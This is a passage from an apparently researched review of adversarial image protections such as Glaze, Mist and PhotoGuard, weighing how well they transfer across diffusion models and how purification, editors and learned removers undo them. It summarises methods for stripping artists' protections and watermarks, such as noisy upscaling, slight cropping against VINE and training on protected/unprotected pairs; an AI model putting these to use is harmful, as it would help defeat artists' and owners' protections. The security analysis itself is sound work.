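Without purification, switching from 1.5 to 2.0 made hardly any difference. PSNR fell for four of the protections, so they disrupted the unfamiliar editor slightly more than the surrogate. It rose for the other two, by 0.04 and 0.08 dB. Zhao and colleagues present DiffusionGuard's rise from 15.24 to 15.32 as a sign of inherent weakness across models, but this is a pixel difference of 43.7 levels instead of 44.1. FID supports their claim a little more, since it was 2 to 11 points lower on 2.0 for every protection, but at 41 to 68 it was still far above the reference row's 18.65.

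Purification made a large difference on both editors. For AdvPaint, EditorClean raised PSNR from 13.83 to 19.35 dB, cutting the typical pixel difference from about 52 levels to 27, and lowered FID from 78.75 to 21.07. Clean pictures put through the same purifier had a PSNR of 19.58 dB and an FID of 19.30, so almost none of AdvPaint's effect was left. PhotoGuard and Mist kept more of their effect, ending about 2 dB below the clean pictures. When the researchers halved the budget to 8/255, all six protections scored between 19.38 and 19.68 dB, about the same as clean pictures.

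Zhao and colleagues considered the higher budget the upper limit of realistic use, since the protected pictures differed visibly from the originals, with average LPIPS distances between 0.26 and 0.46. Glaze limits this distance to 0.05, and only about a third of the artists Shan and colleagues surveyed would post work altered at a limit of 0.2.

EditorClean is an image editor trained to remove noise from pictures, using public pictures with random noise added. It redraws the whole picture based on what it infers the scene contains. Zhao and colleagues stress that this differs from attacks on classifiers, where an altered picture that fails to fool a second classifier keeps the alteration and may fool a third. An editor that the perturbation does not disrupt can produce a new copy without it, which the attacker can then use in any model, including the surrogate.

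They credit part of EditorClean's success to its architecture, a diffusion transformer, which is a newer design than the U-Net, the convolutional network in Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 that the perturbations targeted. They contrast it with GridPure, an older purifier that works patch by patch with a U-Net and gave worse edits. Their reference rows suggest that GridPure's scores are low because it damages every picture, protected or not. After GridPure, protected pictures scored between 16.08 and 16.58 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and clean pictures scored 16.61, so GridPure also removed nearly all of the protection. The comparison shows that EditorClean does less damage, but it is weak evidence that a perturbation must meet a different architecture before it disappears.

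The second purifier, VAE-Trans, stays within the Stable Diffusion family. Zhao and colleagues retrained only the encoder, so that it encodes a noisy picture the same way as the clean one. DiffusionGuard pictures scored 17.66 after purification, and clean pictures scored 17.55. Zhao and colleagues took this as a sign that protections depend tightly on one particular encoder. Yet the same protections carried over to Stable Diffusion 2.0, which also has an altered encoder. Survival seems to depend more on how the encoder changed than on whether it changed, and the VAE-Trans encoder had been trained to ignore small disturbances.

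In a further test at 8/255, purification also restored fine-tuning. The attacker ran DreamBooth on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with pictures of 19 kinds of subject. A classifier recognised the right subject in 59% of generated pictures when the training pictures were unprotected, in 24% when they carried PhotoGuard's perturbation and in 35% when they carried Mist's. After EditorClean, both protected figures rose to 61%.

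### Transformer surrogates and commercial editors

Perturbations can disrupt at least one transformer-based editor, the open model Step1X-Edit, when it is the surrogate. Zhao and colleagues adapted PhotoGuard, AdvDM and Mist to use it as the surrogate, then edited the protected pictures with the same model, using written instructions without masks. The edits differed clearly from those of clean pictures, with PSNR between 17.7 and 20.1 and FID between 118 and 126. After EditorClean, PSNR was between 22.6 and 23.0 and FID between 52 and 57. These figures are not comparable with those in the table, because the editor and the task were different.

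Gradient-based protection therefore works on a transformer when the protector can compute gradients on that same transformer. Edits of protected pictures still matched the written instructions, though. Their CLIP scores, which measure agreement between text and image, were 20.6 to 21.3, compared with 20.35 for edits of clean pictures. The protection changed the picture's appearance more than how well the edit followed the instructions. The surrogate and target were the same model and only the purifier was mismatched, so the test did not measure transfer from one transformer-based editor to another.

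Zhao and colleagues also gave pictures protected using Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the surrogate directly to five editing systems: Seedream, Qwen-Image, Step1X-Edit, ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Pro. They report that all five edited these pictures about as well as clean ones. The published evidence consists of edits of two pictures, a kitten and a cartoon of a girl by a lake, with one instruction each and no scores. From this they conclude that current protections work only when the target editor matches the surrogate.

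The word "only" is too strong, since their own table shows that all six protections disrupted Stable Diffusion 2.0 about as much as the surrogate. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that the protections work on the surrogate and its near relatives and probably fail on unrelated editors. The images support the second half, since six protections and five systems are a fair variety and none of the edits visibly failed. But two pictures selected by the researchers are not enough to show how often a protection fails, or whether some protections do better than others. They also don't show the cause, which could be a different encoder, a different denoiser or some processing that the service applies to uploads.

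### Close relatives and SDXL

Other measurements also show that perturbations carry over between versions 1 and 2 of Stable Diffusion. Van Le and colleagues computed perturbations on version 1.4 and let the attacker fine-tune version 2.1. No face was detectable in 62% of the generated pictures, compared with 63% when the perturbations were also computed on version 2.1.

Zheng and colleagues tried every pairing of versions 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 as surrogate and target, with a perturbation budget of only 4/255. They scored how bad the attacker's output looked, with higher scores meaning worse output. When the attacker fine-tuned version 1.5, the score was 19 for unprotected photos, 32 for photos with perturbations computed on 1.5 itself, and 39 for photos with perturbations computed on 2.1. For each of the three target models, their basic method did best with a surrogate that was not the target.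 So mismatch does not always weaken protection, at least within this family of models.

The likely reason is common ancestry. In *A Grey-box Attack against Latent Diffusion Model-based Image Editing by Posterior Collapse*, Guo, Lei and colleagues (2024) note that the encoder of Stable Diffusion 2.0 is essentially a fine-tuned version of the one in 1.5. Their protection therefore attacks only the encoder, which holds 3.39% of the model's parameters, on the theory that the best part to disrupt is the one most widely shared among models.

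SDXL, a larger successor from 2023, does not share that part. In *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization*, Park, Kang and Ahn (2026) computed perturbations for photos of ten people on Stable Diffusion 1.5, then fine-tuned 1.5, 2.1 and SDXL on the perturbed photos. Their face score multiplies the share of generated pictures with a detectable face by the similarity of those faces to the real person, so a lower score means better protection. ACE is the targeted attack by Zheng and colleagues, and PDM is Park and colleagues' new method, a generator that is trained once and then perturbs each photo in about a second. The first row of the table gives the face score for unprotected photos, and the other rows give the change under each protection.

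| Protection computed on SD 1.5 | SD 1.5 | SD 2.1 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (face score) | 0.406 | 0.454 | 0.662 |
| PhotoGuard | −58% | −58% | +4% |
| ACE | −45% | −31% | +6% |
| Anti-DreamBooth | −24% | −26% | +5% |
| AdvDM | −16% | −19% | +5% |
| PDM | −83% | −83% | −30% |

PhotoGuard lowered the score as much on version 2.1 as on its surrogate. On SDXL, PhotoGuard and the other earlier methods had no effect. PDM lowered the score by 30% on SDXL, compared with 83% on the two older models.

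In the row without protection, SDXL reproduces faces better than the older models do, so an attacker who wants a good likeness has a reason to use it even if he has never heard of PhotoGuard. He then gets the same result as an informed attacker who picks SDXL to avoid the surrogate. A better model can cancel a protection that still partly works. Even against PDM, an attacker who fine-tunes SDXL on protected photos gets a higher face score (0.461) than one who fine-tunes Stable Diffusion 1.5 on unprotected photos (0.406).

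*Location Matters* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether its protection method, SEAL, transfers to other models. SEAL alters only 5% of a photo's pixels, chosen to make the output of the surrogate, the Stable Diffusion 2.1 encoder, as uncertain as possible. The test measures identity similarity, which compares faces through a face-recognition network and is near 0 for unrelated people. After fine-tuning on protected photos, similarity was 0.07 on Stable Diffusion 2.1, 0.03 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.56 on SDXL. In the paper's main test, which used a larger group of people, unprotected photos gave 0.71 on version 2.1.

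A similarity of 0.56 seems to show that the protection failed, but it covers only pictures in which the software found a face, and 69% of the pictures generated by SDXL had none. Yang and colleagues take this as confirmation that SEAL does not depend on its surrogate. It is hard to know how much of the 69% is due to SEAL without a score for SDXL fine-tuned on unprotected photos. The remaining 31% would also be enough for many attackers, because someone who needs one convincing fake can generate pictures until a good one appears, and about one in three will have a face.

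Both groups attribute the drop to SDXL's retrained encoder, whose output Yang and colleagues say is on a different scale. Park and colleagues add that SDXL also replaced the text encoders and the denoiser, so their test cannot show which change caused the drop. The results do fit the encoder explanation, because SEAL and PhotoGuard attack only the encoder and both carried over to the models whose encoder descends from the same original. SDXL is still a U-Net model, so protection can fail without a new kind of architecture.

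### Glaze on a different feature extractor

The most favourable evidence for transfer comes from Shan and colleagues' tests of Glaze, in which the artist computed her perturbation with one encoder and the mimic fine-tuned a Stable Diffusion model that used another. In one pairing, the encoders had different architectures but were both trained on ImageNet, a large general image collection. In the other, the artist's encoder also had different training data, a collection of celebrity faces. Artists still judged the protection successful in more than 90.2% of cases, against about 94% with matched encoders. The success rate was slightly lower when the training data also differed.

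This is difficult to reconcile with the SDXL results, where an encoder attack such as PhotoGuard lost all its protective effect. Several differences might explain it. The artists judged whether a picture captured a painter's style, and they also counted mimicry as a failure if the picture was poor. Software that detects a face and compares it with a photo is less sensitive to flaws in the picture. Glaze also uses its whole perturbation budget to change style. Or the extractors may have been more alike than their labels suggest. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Park and colleagues included Glaze in their mismatched tests, so the 90.2% figure still rests on the developers' own experiment.

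Shan and colleagues also tested their protection on scenario.gg, an online service that trained style models for customers without disclosing its base model. Artists rated the protection successful in over 92% of cases, compared with about 7% for unprotected art. Van Le and colleagues had similar success against the commercial service Astria, which they demonstrated with example pictures. In both cases the protector did not know the target model. But these tests date from early 2023, when Stable Diffusion had no open competitor, so both services may well have been running a model related to the surrogate.

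### Computing on several surrogates

A protector who cannot predict the target model can compute the perturbation on several surrogates at once, hoping that a change that disrupts all of them will also disrupt a model she has not seen. The tool looks for one perturbation that does well on the sum of the surrogates' objectives.

In the toy example, a perturbation meant to work against both encoders disrupts each one less than a dedicated perturbation would. Suppose the decoy is a grey picture with every pixel at 100. The adding encoder gives 520 for the original picture and 400 for the decoy, a distance of 120, and the perturbation made for the subtracting encoder leaves that distance unchanged. The best compromise within the same budget of 16 is roughly +5, −16, −16 and −16. It reduces the distance from 89 to 62 for the subtracting encoder, where a dedicated perturbation reached 40, and from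 120 to 77 for the adding encoder, where a dedicated one would reach 56. Real models that share an ancestor respond to more similar perturbations, so a shared perturbation loses less of its effect on each.

Van Le and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 as surrogates, switching between them because all three would not fit in memory together. Against version 2.0, which was not in the set, 79% of pictures had no detectable face, up from 70% with 1.4 as the only surrogate. The gain is modest, and one surrogate was already working against 2.0. The set also contained 2.1, the closest relative of 2.0, so the improvement may come from including that relative rather than from using more surrogates. Their other test was against 2.1, which was among the surrogates, so it did not test mismatch.

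MetaCloak, from 2024, uses meta-learning to compute a perturbation that has to work across a range of simulated models, and applies random image transformations during the computation. Yang and colleagues say it aims to improve transfer and robustness. When Park and colleagues ran it on Stable Diffusion 1.5, protecting one image took almost 28 minutes and gave a face score of 0.331, compared with 0.443 for unprotected photos and 0.151 for PhotoGuard.

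MetaCloak's advantage showed when the attacker compressed the pictures first. In a test on ten people, compression raised PhotoGuard's score from 0.172 to 0.408, close to the unprotected level, but raised MetaCloak's only from 0.321 to 0.338. Park and colleagues did not test whether MetaCloak's protection carries over to SDXL. The same is true of RID, a network trained against a group of surrogates, which protects a photo in a quarter of a second but scored only 0.362 on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

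Since a generator such as PDM is trained only once, Park and colleagues suggest including several base models in its training, which would take too much computation to repeat for every image. They say it remains an open question whether the protection would transfer to newer models. This approach could extend coverage to any model whose weights the protector can obtain at the time, but a model released after a picture goes online can be included in training only to protect later pictures.

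### Gaps in the measurements

Protective perturbations transfer reliably between versions 1.4 and 2.1 of Stable Diffusion, as five research groups found using different protections, perturbation budgets and measures. On SDXL, the older protections lose their effect and the newest ones keep some of it, but this evidence comes from two studies of ten people each, one of which has no unprotected images for comparison.

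The evidence is thinner for the models that attackers are increasingly likely to use. None of the tests gave scores, without purification, for how well a perturbation computed on a U-Net model works against a transformer-based editor, or how well one computed on a transformer works against a different transformer. Almost all the scores for newer models are for faces. Park and colleagues tested paintings on Stable Diffusion 1.5 but only faces on the other models, so apart from Glaze's own experiment, an artist has little evidence about whether a protection for her style survives a new model.

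The attacker can also bypass the encoder. Yang and colleagues point out that SEAL, like other protections that target the encoder, does not affect methods such as IP-Adapter FaceID, which reproduce a person without fine-tuning on photos passed through that encoder. Against such methods, the perturbation would do nothing even if the base model were the surrogate itself. A protector who asks whether her photos are safe on Stable Diffusion 2.1 therefore also needs to know how the attacker will use it.

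## How far secrecy about the tool has held attackers back

Most academic protections come with public code. Glaze is free to use, but its team keeps the code closed "so as to raise the bar for adaptive attacks". Since 2023, several research groups have attacked Glaze without the code, and others have attacked tools whose code is public. Their results give some idea of how much the closed code has helped.

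### What Glaze keeps secret

Glaze's basic method is public. Shan and colleagues published it in 2023, and the Glaze website refers readers to their paper for the technical details. The paper describes how the tool picks a decoy style, what it minimises and which encoder the team used in its main experiments. The team keeps the source code secret, along with the exact settings of the program that artists download and the details of later changes. An attacker can therefore make a good guess at the surrogate but cannot easily confirm it.

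On its website, the Glaze team compares the tool's effect to ultraviolet light because AI models can see it and people cannot. The team writes that an attack will struggle unless it "knows exactly the dimension Glaze operates on", which differs for each artwork. It also says that ordinary operations such as taking a screenshot, cropping, compressing, resizing and adding noise do not break Glaze. Outsiders can test both claims without the code.

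Glaze runs offline on the user's own computer, which keeps the artwork private but also gives every attacker a working copy to run as often as he likes without anyone noticing. One of the better arguments for hiding a design is that attackers then have to probe the system, which can alert its developers. The developers cannot detect probing when the program runs offline on the attacker's computer. The Glaze team also offers WebGlaze, an invitation-only browser version that runs on rented servers. The team could watch for suspicious use there, but an attacker can download the offline version instead.

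Mist and Anti-DreamBooth have public code, and their papers name the surrogate, so any protection they give cannot come from secrecy. This makes them a useful comparison for Glaze, though an imperfect one because their algorithms also differ from Glaze's.

### Attackers who ignored the design

Hönig and colleagues tested all three tools in a study released in June 2024 and published in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They took 18 pictures by each of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary, and protected them with each tool at its strongest configuration. They ran the public code for Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, but they had to run Glaze's released Windows program, version 1.1.1, as a black box because the Glaze team was unable to share its code.

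The attacker in this test has only protected pictures to learn from, uses tools that anyone can download, and does nothing that depends on how a particular protection works. He fine-tunes Stable Diffusion 2.1, which all three tools were claimed to protect against, so an unfamiliar target model can't explain the results. He tries five methods. One is ordinary training with no countermeasure. Three clean the pictures first, by adding a little random noise, by having a diffusion model repaint them (DiffPure), or by noisy upscaling, which adds noise and then uses an upscaling model to fill in detail. The fifth, IMPRESS++, is more elaborate and needs access to the internals of an image model.

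Paid raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared pairs of generated pictures, one from a model trained on protected art and one from a model trained on the same art without protection. The comparison used ten prompts per artist, and five raters judged each pair, once for quality and once for style. The success rate is the share of judgements in which the rater preferred the picture from the model trained on protected art. A rate of 50% means raters could not tell the difference, so the protection did nothing, and a rate near zero means it worked.

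With ordinary training and no attempt to get around Glaze, the success rate was 30%. Hönig and colleagues calculated that it should have been at most 10% if the Glaze paper's figures held. A rater can reasonably prefer the picture from glazed art only if mimicry of the glazed art succeeded or mimicry of the unprotected art failed. Artists in the Glaze team's study judged that mimicry succeeded 6% of the time on glazed art and failed 4% of the time on unprotected art.

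Hönig and colleagues asked the Glaze team about the gap, and the team shared the training script from its own evaluation. It differed from the script that had weakened Glaze mainly in the software library, the model and the training settings. The script that weakened Glaze was a standard one from Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, so an attacker who had never heard of Glaze could have used it. The protector therefore has to guess both which model the attacker will train and how, and keeping the source code secret makes neither guess more accurate.

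Noisy upscaling was the most effective method, with a median success rate of at least 40% for each of the three tools. The rate for Glaze was 40%, so the closed-source program held up no better than the two open ones. This is weak evidence about the effect of secrecy, though, because noisy upscaling does not rely on knowing any tool's design. It is a variant of a countermeasure that Shan and colleagues had already tried on their own tool, with a weaker result. Hönig and colleagues improved it by considering what the upscaling model had learned to do, which is public knowledge. IMPRESS++, the most sophisticated of the five methods, gave no significant advantage.

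When discussing an earlier attack, the Glaze team had argued that purification only works on famous artists, whose styles the base model already knows. Noisy upscaling does not have this weakness, since it succeeded in 42.2% of comparisons for the historical artists and 43.5% for the contemporary ones. The protection's effectiveness varied a lot between artists. Mimicry of protected art was least successful for artists whom the model imitated badly even from unprotected pictures, so these low scores are partly due to the model.

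The raters were not artists. Hönig and colleagues tried to recruit artists, but most were reluctant to join a study that would show the limits of tools they relied on. They argue that the opinions of ordinary people, as potential customers, still matter. Stricter judges might have noticed more flaws in the pictures from protected art. Hönig and colleagues also report a "best of four" score, in which the attacker keeps the most successful of four methods for each picture. This score beat the unprotected baseline for every tool. The baseline had only one attempt per picture, so the comparison favors the attacker, although a real attacker can also make several attempts and keep the best.

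### What changed in Glaze 2.1

Hönig and colleagues disclosed their results to the makers of the tools before publishing. By then the Glaze team had released version 2.0, and Hönig and colleagues found that it did not withstand their methods either. The Glaze team then confirmed in its own tests that noisy upscaling had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0. It released version 2.1 with "short term tweaks" to the algorithm to resist this attack, and planned a stronger update for later.

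The team's evidence for version 2.1 is a set of sample pictures from three kinds of art: detailed photographs, highly textured work, and work with smooth gradients or flat colours. The team says that noisy upscaling replaces so much of a picture that it removes the artist's own detail along with the perturbation, especially in textured art, and that smooth, flat styles remain the most vulnerable. This is plausible, but when Hönig and colleagues had raters compare the finished pictures with unprotected mimicry, the raters usually found little loss of quality. They judged version 1.1.1, while the team's samples show version 2.1, so the two sets of results do not settle how much the update helped.

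The exchange also shows that a method can be hard to reproduce without its code. The Glaze team first wrote its own version of the upscaling attack from the description it had received. When Hönig and colleagues shared their code, the team found that the original produced better pictures. Even an expert team with a full description had underestimated the method. The same could happen to an attacker who has to rebuild Glaze from the 2023 paper. Closed code therefore probably does hinder anyone who needs an exact copy of the algorithm, but none of the methods that Hönig and colleagues tested required one.

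The update cannot protect pictures that somebody has already downloaded. Artists can process their pictures again and replace them online, but Hönig and colleagues point out that an internet archive may keep the old copies.

### General-purpose editors

Two years later, attackers no longer needed to assemble anything. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, gave protected pictures to ordinary image editors with a short text instruction to clean them up. They used the same approach on every scheme and assumed no knowledge of how any of the protections worked. Their eight case studies covered six schemes, including Mist but not Glaze. They preferred schemes with public code, data or trained models.

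UnGANable, one of the six, perturbs photos of faces so that an older type of image generator cannot reproduce the face and then alter it. Pleimling and colleagues kept only photos that UnGANable had protected successfully, so at first none of the reproduced faces matched the real ones. After one of the editors had cleaned the photos, 78% matched. The protection was also fragile against simple blurring, a much older technique than these editors, which achieved 63%.

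The test on Mist used 19 pictures in Van Gogh's style and compared cleaning with FLUX, an openly available image model, against INSIGHT, an attack built specifically to remove this kind of protection. An automatic classifier placed Van Gogh among its three most likely styles for 1.3% of the pictures generated from protected art, 48.2% after INSIGHT and 74.6% after FLUX. Van Gogh was the classifier's first choice for only 4.1% of the pictures after FLUX, and the base model can already imitate his style, so the result is weaker evidence about a living artist than the 74.6% suggests.

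Three of the case studies concern watermarks, which are hidden marks that let an owner or a model's maker recognise a picture later. Watermarks have no surrogate model in the sense that Glaze has one. The PRC watermark uses a cryptographically pseudorandom pattern that an attacker has no practical way to predict, but an attacker can often erase the mark without knowing the pattern. Redrawing the pictures with FLUX lowered the detection rate from 100% to 26%, and running the 100 hardest cases through OpenAI's GPT-4o lowered it to 6%.

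VINE, another watermark, is the one case where knowing the design made a clear difference. The general-purpose editors lowered its detection rate only to 88%. Pleimling and colleagues then studied how VINE places its mark and found much of it near the edges of the picture. Cropping the picture very slightly lowered the detection rate to 6.6%. They note that this step departs from their rule against tailoring the attack to a particular scheme. The difference between the two results is what one would expect if secrecy helped protect the watermark, but VINE's design is public, and anyone comparing marked pictures with unmarked ones could have noticed where the changes were.

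Pleimling and colleagues also tried giving the protector advance knowledge by building one of the editors into the process that computes UnGANable's perturbation, so that the perturbation would have to survive cleaning. In a test on 17 photos, it survived in about a sixth. The same approach failed completely for SIREN, which marks pictures so that their owner can tell if somebody has trained a model on them. Larger and newer editors were generally better at removing the protections, which suggests that waiting will not help the protector.

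### Glaze 2.1 after ordinary image processing

Some of the processing that weakens Glaze happens without an attacker, because social media sites routinely compress and shrink pictures. In *Evaluating Glaze's Effectiveness*, Nasyrov, Bach and Laube (2025) tested whether version 2.1 survives this. They protected 20 pictures each by Van Gogh, Dürer, Rousseau and Mucha at the highest intensity and longest processing time, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on five versions of each set. Ninety people, who were not required to have expertise in art, looked at genuine works by each artist and then chose the generated pictures that best represented the style.

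The table's last column gives the share of Glaze's effect that the processing undid. Glaze lowered the selection rate by 30.9 percentage points, and compression then raised it by 19.0 points, undoing 61% of the effect.

| Pictures the model learned from | Generated pictures selected | Glaze's effect undone |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 57.4% | |
| Glaze 2.1 | 26.5% | 0% |
| Glaze 2.1, then JPEG compression | 45.5% | 61% |
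| Glaze 2.1, then reduced in size | 42.8% | 53% |
| Glaze 2.1, then blurred and sharpened | 38.2% | 38% |

Glaze 2.1 worked when protected pictures were left unaltered, but it lost around half its effect after the compression and resizing that many sites apply to every upload. The Glaze website's claim that these steps do not break the protection is true only in the sense that some of the effect remained.

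The general pattern is more reliable than the individual numbers. For each artist, participants saw only three generated pictures per condition. Where a model gave uneven results, the researchers generated up to 25 pictures per prompt and chose the best three. For Van Gogh, pictures from models trained on glazed and compressed art had a higher selection rate (68.5%) than pictures from models trained on unprotected art (54.4%). Compression cannot plausibly make protected paintings better training data than the originals, so this 14-point gap gives an idea of how much chance and the choice of pictures can shift a result. All four artists are also historical, and the Glaze team warns that its tool does little for styles the base models already know. Nasyrov and colleagues chose historical artists partly because Hönig and colleagues had found no real difference between historical and contemporary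 ones.

### Learning to undo a tool from examples

An attacker who can run the tool on pictures he already has can collect pairs of originals and protected versions, and with enough pairs he can train a model to reverse the change. This works whether or not he has the source code. The makers of a free tool open to anyone cannot prevent it without restricting who may use the tool.

Kim and Woo (2024), in *GLEAN*, trained a small network to predict Glaze's perturbation from the glazed picture alone. Subtracting the prediction gives a cleaned picture. To get training data, they ran 120,000 AI-generated pictures through several versions of Glaze, including 2.1, and used 100,000 of the resulting pairs. The approach relies on a feature that the Glaze team presents as a strength. Each perturbation depends on the content of the picture it protects, so a model can learn to infer one from the other.

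They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on original, glazed and cleaned works by Doré, Rembrandt and Van Gogh, and asked 20 volunteers which of the three imitations they preferred. For Van Gogh, imitations based on the original works got 51% of the preferences, those based on cleaned works 40% and those based on glazed works 9%. For Rembrandt, imitations based on cleaned works got 43% and those based on originals 41%. For Doré, the figures were 36% for cleaned works and 44% for originals. The test was small, with only 20 volunteers and three famous artists, and the network sometimes removed real brushwork along with the perturbation. But it worked on paintings even though it was trained only on AI-generated pictures.

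The developers of one attack on Glaze would have preferred to train it on real paintings, but the closed program prevented this. Glaze has no command line and runs only on Windows and macOS, so they could not easily use it on the large shared computers where researchers normally do such work. They estimated that glazing a set of paintings from WikiArt, a large online collection, would take four to seven months on one graphics card. They asked the Glaze team for a version suited to cloud computers or a ready-made set of glazed pictures and received no reply. The program's packaging and speed hindered them more than any secrecy about its method, and AI-generated pictures were an adequate substitute.

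### LightShed and the fingerprint of a tool

*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025), presented at USENIX Security, is a more ambitious attack that both recognises protected pictures and removes the protection. It also learns from examples, which were made by running the publicly available tools. Glaze and Nightshade have been downloaded more than 8.8 million times in total, according to the LightShed project page, so an attacker can easily get a copy.

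LightShed detected 99.98% of pictures altered by Nightshade and raised no false alarms on unaltered ones. Detection helps a company even if it can't remove the alterations, because it can discard the altered pictures, train on the rest and avoid the damage Nightshade is meant to do. Artists whose pictures are discarded get what they wanted, but the company no longer has a reason to leave other artists' unprotected pictures alone. Removal is worse for artists who use Nightshade, because the company can then train on their pictures too.

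The explanation seems to be that the perturbations are regular. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, by three researchers at the University of California, Davis, describes LightShed as a network that suppresses a picture's content and reproduces only the perturbation. LightShed then uses the entropy of the result, a measure of how varied and unpredictable it is, to decide whether the picture is protected. The researchers also analysed the perturbations of Glaze and Nightshade and found that both have low entropy, follow the structure of the underlying picture and are consistently detectable. Applying both tools to the same picture made detection easier. An optimiser that follows one encoder's gradient leaves similar traces each time, so someone who has seen enough of them can detect them without knowing which encoder produced them.

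It is less clear how well LightShed works on tools it was not trained on. Foerster and colleagues report that it generalises across techniques, so that a single model can recognise pictures protected by different tools. But recognising a perturbation is easier than removing it, and a model that handles several tools it was trained on may still fail on a new one. If an attack did work on unseen tools, keeping a new tool away from attackers would not protect pictures against it.

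In an outside test, Pleimling and colleagues concluded that LightShed had failed to remove Mist's perturbation, but Mist had so little visible effect in the test that it could hardly show whether LightShed had worked. They used the version of LightShed that its makers had trained for Mist, so this was not a test on an unseen tool. They trained image models on pictures of cats that had been protected with Mist and then cleaned with LightShed, and asked raters to compare the generated cats with ones from unprotected pictures. The raters preferred the cats from unprotected pictures in more than 85% of comparisons. But they showed no significant preference between those cats and cats from uncleaned Mist-protected pictures, so in the first comparison they may have been reacting to damage done by LightShed itself.

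### How few examples are enough

Kim and Woo needed 100,000 pairs. In *BridgePure*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked how few an attacker could manage with. Their attacker has a large collection of somebody's protected pictures and a much smaller set of different, unprotected pictures from the same source, such as pictures the owner posted before she started using protection, photos other guests took at a party, or photographs of paintings in a gallery. He can also use the protection tool but does not know how it works. He runs the tool on his few unprotected pictures to make pairs, then trains a diffusion model from scratch on those pairs to turn protected versions back into originals. Wang, Lu and colleagues call this risk protection leakage.

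Most of their measurements concern a related kind of protection, which alters a set of labelled pictures so that a classifier trained on them learns nothing useful. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, a classifier trained on unprotected pictures is right 94.0% of the time. Nine protections lowered this to between 9.5% and 23.8%. With 500 pairs, which is 1% of the 50,000 training pictures, the attack brought accuracy back above 93% for seven of the nine and to 84% and 87% for the other two. With 4,000 pairs, accuracy was between 92.9% and 93.9% for all nine. These are the best results from four configurations for each protection, so they apply to an attacker who can try several and keep the best.

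An attacker could also add the unprotected pictures to his training set. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, 500 pairs weakened the protection more than adding 4,000 unprotected pictures did, so the attack's benefit came mainly from what the pairs revealed about the tool. On photos of 100 people's faces, a classifier trained on unprotected photos reached 87.8% accuracy. Three protections lowered this to about 2% or 3%, and the attack with 500 pairs raised it back to between 82% and 88%.

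For art, Wang and colleagues tried Glaze 2.1 and Mist on 20 paintings by the contemporary artist Stas Voloshin, with his permission. The attacker had only five or ten of his other paintings to make pairs from, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the cleaned versions of the 20. In the sample pictures they show, the model trained on glazed paintings produced images full of irregular patterns, but the model trained on cleaned paintings did not.

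This is striking because five or ten pairs are very few and version 2.1 was intended to resist purification. But the test covered only one artist, and the results were judged by looking at examples, without raters. An attacker with ten unprotected paintings already has half of the 20 that Shan and colleagues say are enough for mimicry, so the attack may add less in practice than it appears to. It helps most when the artist has published a lot of protected work and very little unprotected work. Many working artists have published mostly unprotected work, since they posted for years before these tools existed.

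Training on pairs of protected and unprotected images, obtained through query access to the tool, does not always help an attacker more than switching to a better general-purpose model. Pleimling and colleagues gave one of their editors, SDXL, extra training on pairs from UnGANable. The share of matching faces rose from 63.7% to 69.7%, but a newer editor that had never seen a pair reached 77.8%.

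Wang and colleagues suggest that protection services check whether users own the pictures they submit. WebGlaze's invitations are a step in that direction. Ownership checks would make it harder to collect pairs of original and protected images, but artists would have to prove who they are, which they do not have to do now when they run Glaze on their own computers. The checks would not apply to copies of Glaze that people have already downloaded.

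### What the closed code has cost, and to whom

None of these attackers used the identity of Glaze's surrogate or its source code. They removed or bypassed much of the protection through ordinary training, by cleaning pictures with general tools, or by studying what the program did to sample pictures. This contradicts the website's claim that an attack has to know which dimension Glaze operates on. Secrecy can only have stopped attackers who needed more than these methods, and so far researchers have rarely needed more.

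Secrecy may matter more where the simple cleaning methods do worst, such as on heavily textured art under version 2.1. If cleaning such a picture also destroys the style, an attacker would have reason to work out exactly what Glaze changed and reverse only that, and the source code would help. The Glaze team had trouble reproducing the upscaling attack, which suggests that working from a description is harder than working from code. How much harder is unknown, because no published experiment has compared open and closed versions of the same protection tool against attackers of equal skill and resources. Comparing Glaze with Mist is a poor substitute, since the tools differ in much more than whether their code is public.

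The closed code has hindered researchers testing Glaze more clearly than attackers. Hönig and colleagues could run it only as a sealed program. Kim and Woo had to settle for AI-generated training pictures. Pleimling and colleagues left Glaze out because they preferred schemes they could reproduce. An artist who wants to know how Glaze performs against a particular new model must rely mostly on the developers' own tests, while an attacker can find out by trying it.

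Some attackers have also been secretive. Kim and Woo said they would not publish their code until the Glaze team had replied, and the LightShed researchers share theirs only on request and only for research. This may have delayed less skilled attackers, who would have to rebuild both methods from the papers. It does not delay anyone using a general-purpose editor, because Pleimling and colleagues have published their code and a user can get much the same result by typing a sentence.

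## Whether the choice of surrogate can serve as a secret key

Closed code has done little to protect Glaze, but a defender of these tools could still argue for keeping one thing secret, the model the tool ran its gradient steps on. If she publishes everything else, including the algorithm, the perturbation budget and the source, then the surrogate is the key and the tool seems to meet Kerckhoffs's principle. An attacker who has read everything published still doesn't know which models the perturbation disrupts, so he can't simply avoid them. He also can't rerun the computation to work out what the tool changed.

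The claim that the choice of surrogate can serve as a secret key is the best defence of relying on mismatch, and it is partly right. Schneier treats whatever must stay secret as part of the key. The formulas behind the tools also let the protector swap in a different encoder or denoiser without changing the rest. The surrogate is therefore separate from the design, but to serve as a key it must still pass the tests of size, ordinary use and replacement.

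### How many surrogates there are to guess from

Suppose the protector picks her surrogate at random from 50 public image models. The size of a key in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possibilities, so her choice is a key of about 5.6 bits. A common cipher key has 128 bits, which gives an attacker about 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys to try instead of 50. If a fine-tuning run takes the 18 minutes that Shan and colleagues reported, an attacker can try all 50 models in 15 hours on one cheap graphics card.

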